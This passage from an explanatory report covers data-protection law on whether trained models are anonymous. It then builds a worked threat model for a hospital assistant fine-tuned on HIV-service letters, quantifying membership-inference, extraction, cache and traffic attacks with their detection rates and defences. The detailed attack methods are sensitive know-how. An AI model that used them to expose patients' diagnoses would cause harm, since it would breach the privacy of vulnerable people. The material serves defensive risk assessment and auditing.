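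In one of its examples, a hospital trains a model on public web text and then fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports, which no longer identify patients directly. Simple queries to the model extract personal data from the web text. The hospital can stop testing there, but it then has to treat the medical reports as equally exposed. Harder attacks may let it show that the reports are better protected. Starting with easy attacks suits the legal test because people are more likely to use them.

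CNIL also says that using a system built around a model that isn't anonymous can fall outside the GDPR if no user, even a malicious one, can access the weights, and if attack tests show that the likelihood of obtaining personal data is insignificant. The GDPR still applies to the model itself. This could help a company that rents out access to a model, but the company has to show that its safeguards hold against attackers who, like Ahmed and colleagues, keep trying.

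If a supposedly anonymous model later leaks personal data, the provider has to check whether the leak is a data breach and, if people are at risk, tell CNIL within 72 hours. CNIL can order the provider to retrain or withdraw the model. But it might not hold the provider liable if the original analysis was sound, the attack relied on an unforeseeable advance and the provider responded properly.

Companies may struggle to run these tests. According to CNIL's *PANAME*, which describes a joint project to build an auditing tool, the research is scattered, published attacks need a lot of work before a company can use them, and there is no standard way to code the tests.

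### The motivated intruder

The UK kept the "reasonably likely" wording after leaving the EU, but its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to consider a specific attacker, the "motivated intruder". In the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, this intruder wants to identify someone, is reasonably competent, and can use the internet, libraries and public documents. The intruder also makes enquiries and may advertise for people who know something about the victim. The test is whether the intruder would probably succeed.

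This description sets a minimum level of skill. For valuable data such as financial records, the ICO tells organisations to consider intruders who have specialist equipment or are willing to commit crimes. Its guidance also lists generative AI chatbots among the tools an ordinary intruder may use, which makes this intruder more capable. Such a person could run a cheap web-searching agent like the one Lermen and colleagues tested, but is unlikely to train the many reference models that LiRA needs.

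The ICO doesn't count an educated guess at who a record describes, even a correct one, as a disclosure of personal data. But if someone estimates a known homeowner's income from the price of her house, the ICO treats the estimate as personal data about her, even if it is wrong. On that reasoning, a landlord's guess from a tenant's posts that she is on parole is also personal data. The two conditions in the EDPB's opinion don't cover this attack, because the model doesn't need to have trained on anything about her.

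The ICO published this guidance in March 2025, according to RPC's *ICO publishes new guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, and put it under review after a new data law passed that June. The guidance covers the release of data in general, so developers have to work out how the test applies to a model's weights.

### Anonymous to one holder, personal to another

The same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and sent some of them to the auditors Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The Court of Justice of the EU held that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal for a recipient who can't identify the people it relates to (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). But the SRB could identify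 the people when it collected their comments, so it had a duty to tell them who would receive the data.

A company that processes data on a client's behalf can't benefit from this difference, because the EDPB judges the data from the client's position. The housing charity's AI supplier therefore can't call case notes anonymous just because it doesn't know who the tenants are.

On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position on the GDPR that would keep the definition of personal data and add an article on when pseudonymised data is personal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the privacy group noyb objects to the change, saying it would narrow the definition in practice and leave companies largely to decide for themselves whether their data is personal. Both could be accurate, since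 a new rule on how to apply a definition can change what it covers without changing its wording.

The same text would make it generally lawful to process personal data for AI without consent, subject to a right to object. A developer would then lose less if its model turned out not to be anonymous. The text is not yet law, and the European Parliament has not yet agreed on its position.

### Realistic attackers or the worst case

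The EU's 2014 guidance was stricter. According to Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom?*, it required organisations to eliminate every means of re-identification, including by destroying the original identifiers. The EDPB's draft, which was open for consultation until 30 October 2026, will replace it once final.

One argument for considering only realistic attackers is that a worst-case attacker can infer personal data from almost any publication. Someone who knows every record but one, as in Salem and colleagues' toy example, can work out the last one from a published total, so a strict worst-case rule would make that total personal data. digidata's *Context Is Not a Loophole* adds a practical argument that if the law makes anonymisation too unattractive, organisations will go on using personal data under more complicated and less transparent arrangements.

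One argument for a worst-case standard is that the developer would otherwise judge which attacks are realistic, and it benefits from deciding that an attack isn't. It also seldom knows who its attackers will be. Its judgement can go out of date quickly as attacks get easier, and it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. With a proof of differential privacy, the developer doesn't have to guess how skilled an attacker is, but it still has to choose a small enough epsilon.

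The European Data Protection Board allows two methods for deciding whether data is anonymous. The "contextual approach" considers what each possible attacker can do. The "simplified approach" ignores those differences, which is easier and gives more confidence but may treat anonymous data as personal. The better choice probably depends on whether the developer can undo a mistake. If only a few employees can query a model, it is reasonable to consider only realistic attackers, since the company can withdraw the model. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so it makes more sense to assume something much closer to the worst case.

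### When the attacker already has the text

The two standards differ most over a model that leaks only to someone who already has some of the text. In a hypothetical case, the charity fine-tunes a model on its case notes and gives the weights to an independent research institute. The model prints the rest of a note only when prompted with the note's exact first 50 tokens. A worst-case standard would make this model personal data for everyone. The table gives the likely answers under the two realistic tests, though neither regulator has published this example.

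| Attacker | EDPB's contextual approach | UK's motivated intruder test |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger with no part of the note | Anonymous, unless notes begin with standard wording that he can guess | The same |
| A former employee who kept the first page | Personal data, if he is likely to get access to the model | Personal data, if there is a reasonable basis for thinking that such a person exists |
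| The charity, which has all the notes | Personal data | Personal data |

Someone who has the whole text can't extract anything more from it, but he may be able to learn that it was in the training data. This reveals nothing about anyone if the text is a web page that thousands of sites have copied. But if a former partner has a copy of the victim's complaint, finding that it was in the training data shows him that she took it to the charity. He probably suspected this already, so the base rate is high and even a fairly weak membership test could convince him.

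If the charity published the weights instead, realistic tests would be close to worst-case tests. Among thousands of tenants, at least one probably has a former partner or colleague who kept the first page of a document about them, and the EDPB's opinion requires the likelihood of extracting personal data to be insignificant for that tenant too.

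## A worked threat model for a hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital with 2,000 staff has fine-tuned its own AI assistant. The hospital and its attackers are imaginary, but the detection rates come from real experiments.

The hospital's HIV service paid for the project and supplied the training data, which consists of 10,000 discharge letters, the summaries a hospital sends to a patient's family doctor. The letters cover every admission of the service's patients, so many are about a broken wrist or a chest infection and never mention HIV. The hospital fine-tuned a public model of about three billion parameters with three passes through the letters. An outside provider runs the fine-tuned model on its own servers and returns text without log-probabilities.

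Staff in every department use the assistant. When someone asks a question, the hospital's server searches current patient records using that person's permissions, then sends the question and what it finds to the provider, which streams back an answer.

Only the HIV service may open its records. The model was fine-tuned on letters from those records, so anyone who can show that a patient's letter was in the training data learns that the patient has HIV. The usual first step in threat modelling is to draw the system, and a security team that does this should notice that permissions protect the search but not the weights. An orthopaedic nurse and an HIV consultant query the same fine-tuned model, even though they may open different records.

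### Five attackers

| Attacker | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Resources | Measure of success | Out of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of staff, such as an orthopaedic nurse | Learn whether a patient has HIV | The assistant's text replies | The patient's name, birth date, appointments and ward letters | Dozens of questions a day for months | A correct answer about one chosen patient | Administrator rights; a colleague's login |
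| Another customer of the provider | Learn which patients the hospital is asking about | His own account, with reply times and cached-token counts | Perhaps the hospital's standard prompts | 1,000 requests an hour | A cache hit on a guess that names a patient | The hospital's account; a break-in at the provider |
| Observer on the hospital network | Learn what a consultation is about | Size and timing of encrypted packets | Which model the hospital uses and which doctor sits where | A laptop and a few thousand recordings of similar traffic | Precision at the topic's real frequency | Decrypting or altering traffic |
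| Outsider who obtains the weights | Learn whether a named patient's letter was in the training set | The weights, and so every log-probability | A copy of the letter; the public model the hospital started from | One graphics card and no query limit | Precision at a realistic base rate | The training letters; current records |
| The provider's own staff | Read about patients | Servers, weights and any logs | Whatever the requests contain | Their employer's tools | One conversation tied to a named patient | Access to the hospital's own systems |

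Most of these entries are assumptions, and a real hospital would have to check them against its contracts and its network. The last column needs the most care, because a thief who copies the weights may find the training letters stored alongside them and would then not need an inference attack. The hospital can exclude that case only if it stores the weights and the letters separately.

The provider's staff belong in the table even if the provider keeps no logs, because they hold the weights and could run the same attack as the outsider.

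### One patient's letter

An insurance investigator has bought the stolen weights and wants to know whether a woman claiming for a broken wrist has HIV. She has sent him her discharge letter, which doesn't mention HIV. Assume that the HIV service follows 1% of the hospital's wrist patients and that all their letters were in the training set. Before he runs any test, the probability that her letter was in the set is therefore 1%.

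His best published method is probably the sliding-window attack that Chen, Du and colleagues tested on fine-tuned models. Their recipe resembles the hospital's, with 10,000 texts, three passes and a model of 2.8 billion parameters. The attack caught 14.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Among 10,000 wrist letters, 100 of them from HIV patients, it would flag about 15 of the 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so about 13% of its flags would be correct:

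(0.01 × 0.146) / (0.01 × 0.146 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 12.9%.

If the attack flags the woman's letter, the probability that she has HIV rises from 1% to 13%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 0.86%, so the investigator learns almost nothing from a negative result.

To set the threshold, he also needs letters from the same hospital that he knows weren't in the training set. If they come from elsewhere, he may end up detecting the hospital's house style instead of membership.

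#### A better reference model

Chen, Du and colleagues tried several reference models on one of their data sets, a collection of synthetic school lessons. The last column applies their detection rates to the wrist patients.

| Reference model | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Precision if 1% of patients are members |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75% | 1.7% |
| GPT-J, a model from a different family | 4.4% | 4.3% |
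| A model from the same family, half the size | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| The exact model that the developer fine-tuned | 14.6% | 12.9% |

The attack works best with the exact starting model, and the hospital can't count on keeping that model's identity secret, since a fine-tuned model's files often include its name. The investigator also doesn't have to train anything. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that runs each text through the target and the public model once, and reports that it caught about three times as many members as an earlier method on one set of news articles.

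The choice of target model made an even larger difference. When Chen, Du and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, which is nearly the same size as the first model, the attack caught 46.7% of members, which would raise the investigator's precision to 32%. With a stricter threshold that wrongly flagged one non-member in a thousand, it still caught 19.3%, and two-thirds of his flags would be correct. He might accept missing four patients in five.

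Those texts were all at least 512 tokens long. When they were cut to 64 tokens, the attack on the first model caught 1.9%, so a two-line letter about a wrist is much safer than a two-page one.

Results on medical text are lower and less consistent. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tested a model that its developers had fine-tuned on questions and answers about hospital records. Without a reference model, they caught 1.46% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, so a positive result would barely change the investigator's estimate of whether a record was in the training data. They call the work preliminary.

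*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) includes two medical data sets. On one, a reference model fine-tuned on similar text raised detection from 7.8% to 16.6%, but the plain loss attack, which uses no reference model, detected 26.6%. On the other, both reference attacks detected less than 2%. The hospital therefore can't assume that 14.6% applies to its own model. It has to run several attacks on that model, using letters it held back from training.

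#### A second copy of the letter

Hospital staff often paste text from one letter into the next, so the training set may contain the wrist letter twice. Chen, Du and colleagues didn't vary the number of copies, but in the OLMo 2 experiment, a second copy of a scientific paper raised detection from about 6% to 14%. If a second copy multiplied the hospital's rate by the same factor, detection would rise from 14.6% to about 34%, and the investigator's precision from 13% to 26%.

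That factor may be too high for fine-tuning, where the model already sees each letter three times. *Win-k* (2025) fine-tuned a small model for one, two and three passes, and found that the second pass made its attack much stronger while the third added little. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports that, for single sentences in pre-training data, the signal hardly changes between one copy and a thousand. Those sentences happened to repeat across a huge collection, whereas the OLMo 2 experiment used whole papers inserted on purpose, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

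A membership inference attack can also wrongly flag a record that the model was never trained on, if the training data included a near-copy. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on news articles, including some that other sites had republished with small changes. They then tested articles that were not in the training data but had near-copies there. The attack flagged 61% of these articles when it used one threshold for all articles, set to flag 1% of ordinary non-members, and 99.7% when it used a separate threshold for each article.

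This affects the investigator in two ways. If the near-copy is a follow-up letter about the same woman, his conclusion is right even though her exact letter wasn't in the set. But orthopaedic letters follow a template, and the near-copy may belong to someone else. Suppose 2% of the letters outside the training set have a near-twin inside it. His false-positive rate would then be

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 61% = 2.2%,

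and his precision would fall from 13% to between 6% and 7%.

He would do better with several of the woman's letters. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) reports that an attack on ClinicalBERT, an older clinical model, reached an AUC of 0.90 with a single note and 0.99 with all of a patient's notes. An insurer who handles years of claims may well have more than one letter.

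### What the nurse can ask

The orthopaedic nurse doesn't have access to the model's weights or log-probabilities, but she may not need them. She can type in a patient's name, birth date, last appointment and consultant, and ask the assistant to draft a discharge letter. The search won't return the HIV service's records because she isn't allowed to open them, but the model might still fill in the letter from what it memorized.

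*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this. A nine-billion-parameter model was trained further on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients. When prompted with only facts that an acquaintance might know, such as age, sex and occupation, the model did little better than chance at revealing six sensitive diagnoses. When given the patient's name, birth date, last visit date, provider's name and practice location, it copied at least one passage of 30 tokens or more from the patient's notes in 95.9% of attempts. The AUC for HIV rose from 0.58 to 0.82, and it was 0.32 lower for matched patients whose notes weren't in the training data. The model had therefore learned the diagnosis from the notes rather than guessing it from the patient's age or sex.

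An appointment reminder contains most of those details, and the nurse has all of them on her screen.

Several features of the study probably make the risk look larger than it would be at the hospital. The model continued raw text, while a chat assistant might refuse or answer differently. Patients had about 14 notes each on average, with much repeated text. More than a third of the memorized tokens were template wording that revealed nothing. In the test with appointment details, all of the model's HIV disclosures were correct, but only about 109 of the test patients didn't have HIV, so a false positive rate of nearly 3% could have gone unnoticed. On a ward where 1% of patients have HIV, that rate would make most of the nurse's positive answers wrong, and she might still believe them.

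### Ranking and controls

The ranking is a judgement in words, not a product of scores.

| Rank | Attacker | Likelihood | Harm | Main control | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Member of staff | High, because 2,000 people have logins and some know the patients | Severe for one patient | No identifiable letters in training; a permission check on every search; review of unusual questions | HIV service staff who misuse records they may open |
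| 2 | Outsider with the weights | Low | Severe for everyone in the training set, and permanent | No identifiable letters in training; encrypted storage, apart from the letters | Identifying details that the hospital failed to remove |
| 3 | Provider's staff | Low | Severe for patients in current requests | No stored conversations; audit rights; servers that staff can't inspect | An engineer who finds a way to watch live requests |
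| 4 | Observer on the network | Moderate | Usually slight | Replies sent whole, without streaming | The length of the reply and the time it took |
| 5 | Another customer | Low | Slight | A separate cache for the hospital, which it tests itself | A change at the provider that nobody announces |

The second and third places could be swapped. The provider's staff can see current patients' records, which the outsider can't. But the provider can dismiss an employee and shut off his access, while nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. A hospital with no right to audit its provider would have good reason to reverse the order.

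The same control is listed first in the first two rows and also limits what the provider's staff can learn from the weights. The hospital may lose little by using it, because the assistant gets its facts about current patients from the search and needs the fine-tuning mainly to learn how discharge letters are written. Staff could write invented letters for the fine-tuning. Removing names and dates from real ones is easier but less reliable, because a patient's job, family and medical history can still identify her, as Ronaghi and colleagues note.

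If the hospital insists on using real letters, it can weaken the attacks in other ways. Chen, Du and colleagues tested three defences on their first model. The first column gives the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate, and the second the model's perplexity (lower is better).

| Training method | Members caught | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14.6% | 3.49 |
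| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 7.8% | 3.85 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 1.9% | 4.77 |
| LoRA (rank 16), which trains a small add-on | 2.9% | 3.88 |
| Paraphrasing the most influential texts | 1.2% | 3.48 |

Paraphrasing looks best here, since it almost defeated the attack without reducing quality. But a paraphrased letter still states the diagnosis, so paraphrasing may do nothing to stop the nurse. LoRA has a similar weakness. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used LoRA to fine-tune four small models on text containing email addresses and phone numbers, then prompted the models with the words before each one. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced almost none of the addresses and numbers that had appeared once, 16.4% of those that had appeared five times and 64.4% of those that had appeared ten times.

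The hospital can't use these results to determine how many copies are safe. Al Sahili and colleagues extracted about a third of the phone numbers that appeared in only one of their Llama model's training emails, perhaps because they trained the model differently or because the emails were already public.

When models were fine-tuned with differential privacy at ε = 5, Noor and colleagues extracted no details, even those repeated 50 times in the training data. The loss of accuracy varied a great deal between models. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 79% to 47% for Llama 3.2 1B but only from 87% to 74% for Gemma 2 2B. Private pretraining alone didn't protect the fine-tuning data. VaultGemma, which was pretrained with differential privacy but fine-tuned without it, reproduced 45.8% of the details it had seen 50 times.

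The hospital should test for both membership and extraction, since Noor and colleagues found that the sliding-window score was barely better than chance at predicting which details a model would print (AUC 0.54). It should also count exposure by patient, because someone with 20 letters has her address in the training set 20 times and may be among the sickest patients.

### Changes that would force a revision

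Returning log-probabilities for submitted text would change the threat model most. The sliding-window attack needs only those log-probabilities from the target, so changing this one setting would let any staff member with a login and a copy of the public model do what the table lists as possible only for someone with the weights.

A nurse who tested 100 wrist letters out of curiosity would still learn little. She could expect one false alarm and would have only about a one-in-seven chance of identifying the single patient with HIV. But suppose she has seen a box of tablets on one patient's locker and thinks there is a 30% chance that he has HIV. A flag would raise that to 86%. Keeping the setting off removes the easiest method, but some risk remains because the quiz attack needs only text replies.

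A new base model could matter nearly as much, and the hospital might treat the change as routine maintenance. Chen, Du and colleagues tested two models of about three billion parameters and found detection of 14.6% on one and 46.7% on the other. Detection also rose with model size within one family. Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, likewise found that smaller clinical models leaked less. The hospital should repeat its tests before each upgrade.

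Sharing a cache would move the other customer up from last place, though by how much depends on how the hospital builds its prompts. The hospital could end up sharing one without any change at the provider, for instance if it began to buy access through a gateway that pools its customers. An attacker's guess would have to match the hospital's instructions to the assistant, which a stranger is unlikely to know but a former employee may have a copy of. If those instructions come first and a button then adds "Summarise the record of patient" and a seven-digit number, the former employee could check one number with one request. A hit would tell him that someone at the hospital had asked about that patient within the past few minutes or hours, so the patient is probably there now.
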